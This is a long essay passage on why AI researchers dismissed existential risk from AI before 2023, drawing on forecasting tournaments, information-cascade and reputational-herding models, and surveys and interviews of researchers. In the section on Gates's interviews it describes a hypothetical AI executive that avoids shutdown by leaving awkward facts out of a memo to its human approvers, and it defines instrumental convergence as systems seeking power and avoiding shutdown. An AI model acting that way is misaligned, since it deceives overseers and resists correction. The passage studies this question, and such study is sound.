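### Whether the judgment was reasonable

People who predicted that human-level AI was coming soon had a poor record. In 2014 Brooks cited an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about AI, of 95 predictions made since 1950. Experts had done no better than non-experts, and forecasters tended to expect human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing. Sceptics had good reason to discount the next such prediction. But Brooks inferred from this record that "no one knows", and the same evidence should have made him less confident in his own estimate that human-level AI was centuries away.

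By 2015 there was also evidence on the other side. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all his contemporaries were seeing progress they hadn't expected. His example was a four-legged robot that regained its balance after one of its designers kicked it. On a standard test of identifying photographs, Google's network made errors 4.8 percent of the time and people about 5 percent. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that the field's knowledge had "gaping holes". Richard Sutton, another leading researcher, gave human-level AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10 percent chance of never arriving. If Sutton's estimate was roughly reasonable, Feigenbaum was much too confident in saying "eons".

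If researchers' forecasts had been well balanced, progress should have come later than they expected about as often as it came sooner. Five breakthroughs came earlier than Bengio expected, which would have had a one in 32 chance of happening if the forecasts were balanced and the results independent. But the results weren't independent, because all five involved deep learning, and self-driving cars came later than boosters like Elon Musk had predicted. Both facts weaken the evidence, but the early breakthroughs were still a reason to shorten timelines.

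Even people who were trying hard to be accurate underestimated what came next. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament with incentives for accuracy, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. Some were experts in the relevant subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of good predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to the scores that language models went on to reach:

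| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. One such miss proves little, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but these misses were all in the same direction. If forecasters like these still underestimated AI progress in 2022, the researchers of 2015 need not have been careless to make the same kind of mistake with less evidence.

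It was much less reasonable to conclude that the question could wait. That required a view about how long preparation would take or how much warning there would be, and Feigenbaum's and Ng's remarks about how far off the risk was didn't include one.

Some researchers had seen this well before deep learning took off. In 2009 the main professional association for AI held a meeting at Asilomar in California, where David McAllester led a panel on the long-term consequences of AI. He had helped develop the ideas behind chess programs such as Deep Blue, according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, so he knew well what machines of the time could do. Bart Selman of Cornell, who co-organised the panel, told Khatchadourian that the general mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". McAllester didn't say it would happen soon, but he said he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 percent certain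 that people were safe for 50 years, because that felt like hubris.

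## The view that researchers followed one another

David Krueger, the student who argued with Bengio by email, knew before 2012 of the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown. But he assumed that AI researchers "must have good reasons" not to fear human extinction, he recalled in *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 *New Scientist* article.

It was sensible for an outsider to assume that at least some specialists had checked the risk, since they seemed calm. The assumption is much less safe when specialists make it about one another.

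### How a cascade forms

Sensible people can agree on a wrong answer that they would have avoided by pooling what they knew. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens, and one of its examples is the refereeing of journal papers. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean a little towards rejecting it, because the earlier referee may have noticed a flaw, and should lean further after two rejections.

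Suppose three AI researchers, Ann, Bob and Carol, take turns deciding whether to dismiss the risk or call it serious. At first, both answers seem equally likely. Each researcher then thinks about the question and forms a private impression, called a signal, which is right 70 percent of the time. Bob and Carol also hear what earlier colleagues concluded, but not why. Assume, only for this example, that the risk really is serious. The researchers' names come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

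Ann has only her own signal, so she says what it suggests. Bob can work out her signal from what she said. If his signal agrees with hers, he says the same thing. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If Ann and Bob disagree, Carol learns nothing from them and relies on her own signal, as Ann did. If both dismiss the risk, she knows that Ann's signal favoured dismissal and that Bob's probably did, although he may have tossed a coin. Together their choices favour dismissal by about 3 to 1. If Carol's own signal is that the risk is serious, it favours that answer by only 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, so she should dismiss the risk despite her signal. Everyone after her knows that she would have dismissed the risk whatever her signal, so they learn nothing from her choice. They are therefore in the same position as she was, and they all dismiss the risk too.

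Ann wrongly dismisses the risk 30 percent of the time. When she does, Bob joins her if his signal is also wrong (30 percent) or if it is right but the coin toss leads him to dismiss the risk anyway (35 percent). The chance that both dismiss the risk is therefore 0.30 × 0.65, or 19.5 percent. The chance that both call it serious is 0.70 × 0.85, or 59.5 percent. In the other 21 percent of cases they disagree, and the next two researchers choose as if they were the first. In the long run, 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7 percent, of cascades are wrong.

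One researcher working alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, and a field of thousands who follow one another would do only slightly better. If 101 researchers instead shared their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Ten unanimous verdicts that AI is safe would multiply the odds of safety by about 4,800 if they were independent, but by only about 3 if they came from a cascade. Ten thousand verdicts from a cascade would also multiply the odds by about 3.

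Expertise and high stakes don't reliably stop people from following one another. The 2021 review describes an experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. It also cites evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

AI research fits the model only partly. In the model, people see one another's conclusions but not the reasons for them, whereas Ng, Brooks and LeCun gave their reasons in public. Still, more people hear a quip about Mars than the argument behind it. The model also gives people only two options. If they can express finely graded opinions, each opinion usually reveals something about the speaker's evidence, and others go on learning. McAllester expressed a graded opinion when he said he couldn't be 99 percent certain of 50 safe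 years. But Khatchadourian found in 2015 that it was difficult to take a middle position in public, partly because Bostrom's book had polarised the debate. Cascades form easily when a debate has only two sides.

### Saying what colleagues say

In reputational herding, unlike in a cascade, people may not believe what they say. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) described managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore good information of their own because they care about their reputations in the job market.

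In this model some managers are smart and others are dumb, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth", while dumb ones observe random noise (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides). If two managers disagree, an employer will suspect that at least one of them is dumb. If they agree and both turn out to be wrong, the employer may decide that anyone would have made the same mistake, so a manager who copies another can share the blame.

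Scharfstein and Stein thought the effect depended on smart managers making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. A manager who wants to look clever will choose whatever is most likely to turn out right, and an earlier manager's choice is evidence of which choice that is.

If colleagues judge forecasters only by whether they turn out to be right, a researcher has a reason to dismiss unlikely disasters, even those worth preparing for. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real, and that preparing for it would cost $1 million while facing it unprepared would cost $10 million. The expected cost of doing nothing is $2 million, so the researcher should tell people to prepare. But dismissing the danger is better for the researcher's reputation, because the dismissal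 will be right four times in five. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe the equivalent for investments, where a manager backs a project that will probably succeed even though the possible loss makes it a bad bet. Fermi thought it was cautious to play down a 10 percent possibility, and doing so is also safer for a scientist's reputation.

Fear for one's reputation can also produce pluralistic ignorance, because doubters who keep quiet can't tell that others share their doubts. What people later say should differ depending on which of these three kinds of following occurred.

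| | Information cascade | Reputational herding | Pluralistic ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private view at the time | Agreed with the field | Doubted the common view | Doubted it, but thought others believed it |
| Likely explanation later | Assumed that others had good reasons | Feared for a job, grant or good name | Thought few others were worried |
| What would end it | New public evidence, even if weak | A lower price for speaking | Finding out what others think |

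This view doesn't cover researchers who would have dismissed the risk anyway. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but doesn't after learning that they decided against it. By that definition, researchers who saw the same clumsy software and independently drew the same conclusion were not herding.

### Asilomar, 2009

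Leading AI researchers discussed the danger at a meeting at Asilomar, California, before deep learning took off. The organiser was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had been elected president of the field's main professional association in 2007. Until then, according to Khatchadourian, the association had paid virtually no attention to the social implications of AI. Horvitz thought it would be useful to ask whether researchers could prepare for a poor outcome, even one they considered crazy or improbable. He picked Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic research.

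Most of the participants were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people. Their reasons were that nobody knew whether intelligence could grow like that, or whether software could rewrite itself without crippling breakdowns, and that no programmer had ever written code that could substantially improve itself. The panel on long-term consequences concluded that researchers needed to do more technical work before they could evaluate the dangers. But it also advised them to concentrate on nearer concerns, which made it less likely that anyone would do that work.

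Members of the panel also worried that the meeting itself was a response to "a perception of urgency" created largely by transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as death. They feared that the meeting might raise unfounded alarm. A scientist can reasonably worry about causing a panic, but whether the argument was correct didn't depend on who had raised the subject.

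Bart Selman's recollection that the mood was "it's all academic" could describe people who followed one another or people who each reached the same view on their own. McAllester disagreed with the mood while leading the panel, so dissent was at least possible. The panel's members also met to exchange reasons, which people in the cascade model can't do. Researchers who weren't there had much less information. A student who heard about the meeting in 2010 would have known that eminent people had looked into the matter and advised working on something else, and might reasonably have looked no further.

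Bostrom gave Khatchadourian a blunter explanation for the lack of serious work. He said the subject had traditionally belonged to cranks, science fiction and retired physicists who pontificate in popular books, and academics didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". He had been part of the transhumanist movement since the 1990s, so he knew this prejudice well. He also had a motive to prefer this explanation to the possibility that academics had found the arguments weak.

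Some of the critics' language supports him. Oren Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion" and that one doesn't want to criticise other people's religions. These remarks describe the people who worry, and a junior researcher who read them would have expected to be described the same way for voicing the worry.

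### "A taboo topic"

Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, has made the most direct claim that fear kept researchers quiet. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and that researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. He said this had delayed public discussion by years.

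Krueger's own experience partly fits this view. In *Diary of a Doomer* he writes that he was "basically laying low" when he arrived in Montreal in 2013, because he wasn't sure how people would react. The first time he remembers the subject coming up was over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. He answered that it would "eat the earth". After the argument on Bengio's mailing list, he considered himself "out of the closet". He recalls that nearly everyone he then talked to about the risk mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. From about 2016, he says, people at conferences were polite but incurious, as if he belonged to a cult and they wanted to change the subject.

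He sounded more hopeful in his email to that list, writing that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He was trying to win over sceptical colleagues, so he had a reason to make the subject sound respectable, but the claim would have been strange if nobody dared to mention the subject. He also contradicted his supervisor in front of the whole group and still became a professor. In 2015, when researchers could still lose esteem over the subject, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and Khatchadourian reported that researchers applied for the money rather than mocking him.

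The fear may still have been real, since a student who dropped the subject in 2014 to protect a career would not be testifying to a parliament about it. But Krueger's account of that fear is second-hand, and he didn't tell the committee about anyone who had lost a job or a grant. He also said that when he entered the field "nobody was really thinking about" extinction. People who hadn't thought about the danger had no opinion to hide, so the taboo probably explains more about the years after Bostrom's book than about the years before it.

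### Who admits to following, and who admits to silence

Aaronson says he deferred to his computer science colleagues, and Krueger says he deferred to AI researchers in general, as the cascade model predicts. But Aaronson also saw no way to make progress on the problem, so he might have avoided it even without his colleagues' example. Krueger stopped deferring in the way the model suggests. He went to Montreal, asked researchers for their reasons, and found that they didn't have good ones. A cascade could not have lasted if more people had asked.

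Researchers who say they hid their fears are harder to find. Krueger kept quiet for a while as a student, and Hinton seems to have held back for some weeks or months before he left Google. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the 2023 extinction statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". This describes pluralistic ignorance, but Hendrycks was promoting the statement, and he was talking about 2023.

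Krueger recalls that from about 2021 professors and other researchers began to come to him with serious worries about extinction. Some researchers, he says, would hint at their concern and see how others reacted before saying more. This suggests that they didn't feel free to discuss the subject.

None of the four converts says that he was privately afraid in the 2010s and kept quiet to protect his career. Hofstadter was afraid, but he said so to a room full of Google engineers. Such a claim would be flattering, because it would mean the researcher had been right about the risk all along, rather than wrong about the date or wrong to trust his colleagues. If many eminent researchers had been hiding such fears, more of them would probably have said so by now. That reasoning doesn't extend to junior researchers, who had more to lose and whom journalists rarely ask.

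### Whom Hinton and Bengio could have followed

Hinton and Bengio were secure leaders with a long record of dissent, so it is hard to name anyone they would have been following. Economic research on reputation gives this objection some support. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that stock analysts with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own information more and can survive a mistake. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes conditions under which investment managers with good reputations gather their own information and those with poor reputations copy others. But the prediction about stock analysts differs from earlier research, and reputation may not work the same way for scientists as it does for fund managers.

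Bengio has said that his old arguments were common among AI researchers, but this doesn't show whether he got them from his colleagues or they got them from him. If his colleagues were copying him, that would still fit the view that researchers followed one another, because someone had to make the arguments first.

Bikhchandani and his co-authors call such people fashion leaders. Suppose everyone knows that Ann is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else 70 percent. When Bob's signal conflicts with Ann's, he now copies her instead of tossing a coin, and so does everybody after him. Each of them is right to defer to the better expert, but the whole field then depends on Ann's signal alone and is wrong 29 percent of the time, compared with 24.7 percent when nobody stood out.

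If Bob, the second speaker, overrates his own judgment and always says what his signal suggests, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 24.7 to about 19 percent, because later researchers can learn from him as well as from Ann. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, used a different remedy. Its judges voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges committed themselves before they heard from their elders. AI researchers in the 2010s had no such rule. As Krueger remembers it, the media were keen to hear from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and all three played down the danger.

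If younger researchers copied the three pioneers, then Hinton's and Bengio's reasons for dismissing the risk show how good the evidence behind the first judgments was, but not why the rest agreed. Even if each of the three had judged the risk independently and was right 70 percent of the time, their agreement would have multiplied the odds that AI was safe by only (7/3)^3, or about 13, and the thousands who copied them would have added no further evidence.

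Hinton's and Bengio's opinions were not very reliable guides either, since Bengio had given little thought to controlling AI and Hinton had not pursued his doubts about it. A student who picked up only Hinton's conclusion would have thought the danger wasn't serious, when Hinton mostly believed it was distant.

But the pioneers can't have started the dismissal. Aaronson was following his colleagues in 2008, and the Asilomar panel met in 2009, when neural networks were still unfashionable and their inventors had limited influence. At most, the pioneers passed an existing opinion on to the thousands of people who entered the field after 2012, and there is little direct evidence even for that. Krueger disagreed with his supervisor, and his labmates, who were well placed to copy Bengio, mostly seemed surprised that anyone had views on the subject.

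### Why warnings didn't break it

In the cascade model, a consensus is easy to break. After two researchers dismiss the risk, the odds favour dismissal by 3 to 1, and they stay there however many more researchers do the same. One piece of public evidence that the risk is serious, as strong as a single researcher's signal, reduces the odds to about 1.3 to 1. The next researcher who privately thinks the risk is serious will then say so. A better-informed person who speaks late can also break the consensus, because they have less reason to copy others.

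Stuart Russell, a leading textbook author who was raising the danger in public by 2013, should have been able to break the cascade. But an expert can do that only if others regard him as one, and Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as "GOFAI". The term is short for "good old-fashioned AI" and refers to the methods that came before machine learning. Russell's specialism was a fair reason to discount his opinion on how fast neural networks would improve, but not his main argument, which was about giving a powerful machine the wrong objective and applies to neural networks as much as to any other system.

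The consensus weakened in January 2015, when the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the risk. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting led to the institute's first big open letter, in which many prominent researchers called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". But according to Krueger, most of the field remained unconcerned.

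A pure cascade should not have survived so many warnings. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that conformity lasts longer when it rests on penalties, because it gets stronger as more people conform. The persistence of the dismissal after 2014 therefore fits reputational herding better than a cascade, unless researchers gave the warnings no weight because they came from a philosopher, a physicist and an AI researcher from a different school. It also fits independent judgment. A researcher who was relaxed because the machines seemed a century away would have learned nothing new about the date from Bostrom and Russell, whose arguments were about control.

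The speed at which researchers changed their minds in 2023 also doesn't show whether they had been following one another. If they had been, their shared view would have collapsed that quickly. But ChatGPT was strong evidence, and it would have changed the minds of researchers who were thinking for themselves too.

Some of the alarm may have spread by imitation too. Roose reported that the extinction statement went first to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and then to the major AI laboratories, where employees signed it. Bikhchandani and his co-authors recommend starting with a community's leaders when trying to change its behaviour, because others follow them. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who signed, had second thoughts within two days. Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

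## The view that most researchers had not examined the question

When David Krueger went to Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, he expected to find that AI experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, were eager for AI to replace humanity, or had not thought about it. He recalls that most had not thought about it, though he met some who welcomed replacement. If he is right about the field as a whole, few researchers had formed a judgment about the risk, either independently or by copying their colleagues.

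Krueger's evidence comes from one laboratory and about a decade of arguing with researchers he met. In *New Scientist*, he called the main reasons for the neglect "cultural and historical". AI had been through several rounds of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks, such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers assumed they were ignorant, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments either. He thinks his colleagues engaged with Bostrom's book only because the press coverage annoyed them and they felt they had to defend themselves.

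Some researchers met the argument very late. Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google, writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that 2019 was the first time he heard anyone seriously suggest that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes. Bostrom's book had been out for five years by then. OpenAI had invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss its new language model, GPT-2. Carlini, who was well placed to judge the model, went to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable, and he still thinks he was basically right about GPT-2.

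### Not looking and looking away

Researchers can fail to examine a question through ordinary inattention or motivated avoidance. Someone who works on labelling photographs has limited time and a next paper that has little to do with the fate of humanity, so they can reasonably leave that question to the people who are presumably working on it. In motivated avoidance, the researcher finds the thought painful, accepts the first reassuring argument and stops there. Bengio's "looking the other way" is the clearest example of this.

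Inattention and avoidance look much the same from outside, since in both cases the researcher has read little and has a short answer ready. But an inattentive researcher will probably examine the question when doing so takes little effort or when the question starts to affect their work. For someone avoiding the question, the effort of reading was never the main obstacle. They will probably examine it when the conclusion becomes easier to bear, perhaps because they have retired or because there is now something useful to do about it.

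Krueger remembers researchers staying incurious after 2014, even though the argument had become much easier to find. This looks like avoidance, but the easiest version to find was the one in newspapers, which featured evil robots. A researcher who had read only that version could honestly believe that they had seen the argument and that it was bad.

The release of ChatGPT provides another test, because it made the question more relevant without making the answer more comfortable. Researchers who started reading about the risk then did what we would expect of people who had not been paying attention. Bengio was one of them, but he says he had been avoiding the subject, so the test can be wrong about an individual. It may still be informative about large groups.

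### What AI experts knew

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked AI experts how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through a fellowship in Cambridge.

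The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it. It leaves out "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew.

| Term | Rough meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Most goals give a system reason to seek power and avoid shutdown | 63% |
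| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A family of statistical models | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here, because the argument that misalignment would lead to loss of control depends on it. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the idea fairly well or well. Field's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Someone who doesn't know the idea has probably not studied the case for loss of control in depth.

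They may know the idea without knowing its name, though. About half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. The survey also covered machine-learning terms, and two in five experts didn't know what a Markov random field is, so it isn't strange that three in five didn't know a term from AI safety. The result reflects ordinary inattention, since researchers don't read much outside their own specialty.

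Field's survey came after the public alarm of 2023 and front-page coverage of the subject, so familiarity was presumably lower in 2015. People interested in safety may also have been more likely to answer, in which case unfamiliarity was more common than the table shows.

One survey from the 2010s seems to count against this view. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues questioned 524 researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Only 3 percent said they were "not familiar at all" with AI safety, and 68 percent thought the field should give it more priority. But the survey described safety so broadly that a researcher who worried about self-driving cars hitting pedestrians could sincerely claim to be familiar with it. Even so, only 15 percent called themselves "very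 familiar".

### Ninety-seven conversations

Interviews can show how people respond to an argument, which a questionnaire about whether they recognise a term cannot. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, put the argument for AI risk to 97 AI researchers in conversations lasting 40 to 60 minutes. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five had been recommended.

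Gates sent cold emails that offered payment and asked for views on the benefits and risks of AI, without mentioning AI safety. That was a good choice, because people already interested in safety had no special reason to accept, and people who disliked the subject had little warning that it would come up. However, Gates thought that usually fewer than 5 percent of people responded, and that friendly people who had time to spare or wanted the money were more likely to do so.

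About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. In the discussion below Gates (2022), *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a reader commenting on the first 11 transcripts objected that many researchers know the arguments well and have often read at least part of Bostrom's book. Gates replied that five of those 11 researchers had been picked individually and had thought an unusual amount about alignment, whereas most of the conference authors had not heard of it or thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

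Gates put two arguments to the researchers, using the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit. The first was that highly intelligent systems will dangerously fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For instance, the AI executive might leave awkward facts out of a memo to the humans who had to approve its plans.

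Fifty-five interviewees accepted the first argument at some point, and 55 accepted the second. But 58 of the 95 people who responded to the first argument also rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Some of this overlap may come from careless labelling, because one person did most of it and nobody checked all of it. People also contradict themselves when they are working out an opinion as they talk. Nine of the 30 interviewees who said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive also estimated when it would arrive.

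Among the roughly 57 interviewees who had not heard of alignment, 30 accepted the first argument. A few may have agreed just to please an interviewer who was paying them. Still, if more than half of the people new to a subject accept its central claim within an hour, it is hard to believe that the field had already considered and rejected it.

Some of those who disagreed expected developers to solve alignment problems in the ordinary course of building AI, or to catch them in testing. Others thought that nobody would give a system such a badly designed objective, that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. The most common objections to the second argument were that developers would design the objective differently and that people, or other AI systems, would supervise the machine. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and 11 thought other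 large-scale risks were more dangerous.

LeCun had defended some of these objections at length against Russell, so those were not improvised. But a researcher can raise the same objection after long thought or because it is the first thing that comes to mind. Gates also noticed that many researchers assumed that companies, governments or society were handling the problem, or would handle it. Someone who hadn't paid attention to the problem would need to assume something like that, and someone who was avoiding it would find the assumption comforting.

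### How many shifted

Gates asked 58 of the interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of them (41 percent) said yes. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If everyone who wasn't asked would have said no, the share for the whole group is 25 percent.

At the end of July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so it can't explain these answers. But there was no comparison group, and Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the first argument, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the rest.

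These results support inattention more than avoidance as the explanation. Gates gave researchers a way to consider the question in an hour of paid conversation, and many did so, changed their minds about something and willingly answered questions about it months later. Researchers protecting themselves from a painful thought should have been less open. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* also reports no big difference between academics and people in industry in their sympathy for the arguments. If researchers avoided the subject to protect their income, those in industry should have been less sympathetic.

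Avoidance could still explain why so few acted, since it is easier to accept an argument in conversation than to let it affect one's work, as Bengio found after reading Russell. But the interviewees gave reasons that busy specialists would give about any unfamiliar topic. Gates has answers from 55 people about whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of those 13 said that they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The people who declined mostly had other priorities and skills.

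### Whether knowing more makes people worry

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, but the relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, and −0.30 with agreeing that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. It can therefore account for about 5 and 9 percent of the variation in those answers, respectively (the squares of the correlations). Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

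Even these figures may depend heavily on a few people. Safety researchers rated the claim that people overstate the risks at an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics rated it at 3.27. Field measured familiarity with instrumental convergence from 0 to 4. If the safety researchers scored two points higher on it than everyone else, the difference between them and the others could produce more than half of the −0.23, even if knowing the term made no difference among the others.

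Those safety researchers probably didn't become worried because they came across a term. People who already worry about the risk have more reason to read about it than people who find it silly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also found much more concern among researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, but considered it unclear how to interpret the difference. In Gates's interviews, having already heard of safety or alignment was only weakly associated with being sympathetic.

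An experiment can separate the two directions, and Field ran a small one. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage was by Russell, one was Bill Joy's warning about other technologies, and one was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Ratings drifted slightly towards concern, but there was no significant effect.

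Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The passages took less than five minutes to read, whereas Gates talked with people for most of an hour and answered their objections. The two results are compatible if a few paragraphs have little effect and a conversation has more, but only Field's study had a control group.

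It is therefore uncertain how many researchers would have become worried if they had looked into the question in 2015. Some would have reached LeCun's conclusion. But the claim that most hadn't looked doesn't depend on what they would have concluded.

### Borrowed opinions and missing ones

Researchers who have never thought about a question may still have to answer it, at a dinner or for a journalist. The easiest answer is whatever their colleagues seem to think, so an opinion can spread among people who haven't examined it. At worst, thousands of researchers then share an opinion based only on what the first person to state it knew.

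But a field can also neglect a question even if its researchers don't copy one another or know one another's opinions. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers independently has a one in 1,000 chance of taking it up. On average one of them will, but there is a 37 percent chance that nobody does. Each can reasonably assume that somebody in a field of 1,000 must be working on it.

In conversation, people who adopted someone else's opinion should have an answer ready and be able to say who shares it, while people who ignored the question should have to come up with an answer on the spot. Krueger's labmates and many of Gates's interviewees sound more like the second group. But Gates's evidence is indirect, because it comes from 2022. Among the interviewees with a known start date, the median had begun a doctorate six years earlier, so about half of that group weren't yet in the field when Bostrom's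 book came out.

Researchers could also neglect the risk from AI while still exercising independent judgment. They could think hard about when advanced AI would arrive, conclude that it was a century away, and therefore never ask how hard it would be to control. Gates's interviews fit this pattern. In them, expecting advanced AI to arrive at all was close to a precondition for worrying about it, and people with shorter timelines were more interested in alignment research. On this account, researchers judged for themselves how soon advanced AI would come, and outsiders took that as a judgment about whether it would be safe.

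All four researchers who changed their minds had given the subject some thought by the mid-2010s, so they are poor examples of people who had simply neglected it. This is only weak evidence against Krueger's description of everyone else. Researchers who never had a view have no change of mind to explain, and journalists don't ask people why they failed to think about something. If most of the field had never considered the question, there would be almost no published testimony showing it.

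## How far people can report why they once believed something

All three explanations for the field's dismissal of AI risk depend partly on what researchers remember. People can be wrong about what they once believed and why. Old interviews can correct a mistaken memory of what someone believed, but they are much less help in explaining why, because the person may not have known even at the time.

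### Students who forgot changing their minds

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) calls a 1973 experiment by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman "truly stunning". Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued persistently for the other side.

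Most of the students who had favoured busing turned against it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original answers, warning that they would check. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. Nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind. Students in a control group recalled their old opinions accurately.

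A later experiment on a different subject found a similar but smaller effect. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, chose 128 students with firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to 11 weeks later, the students read an article for or against it. Those who read an article against their own view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on a scale from 1 (firm belief) to 5 (unsure). They remembered having started at 3.58, three-quarters of the way from their original rating to their new one. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same result.

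Part of that error probably had nothing to do with students changing their minds, because students who read an article they agreed with also remembered their old belief as milder than it was, by 0.42 points. The researchers had picked people who gave strong answers on one day, and some of them would have given milder answers on another. This could account for about a third of the error.

Hinton and Bengio say they once dismissed the risk from AI. If their memories worked like the students', they would now say they had always been rather worried. A theory by the psychologist Michael Ross, which Wolfe and Williams summarise, may explain the difference. Ross proposed that people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from their present one and asking whether they are likely to have changed. The students assumed they hadn't changed, but Hinton and Bengio know they have, because journalists keep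 asking them about it, so they are more likely to exaggerate the change than to forget it.

A researcher whose opinion drifted over several years, with no old interviews showing otherwise, could sincerely claim to have taken the risk seriously all along. Someone who remembers it that way would not write an essay about having been wrong, so such people are missing from the published accounts.

### What hindsight does to a forecast

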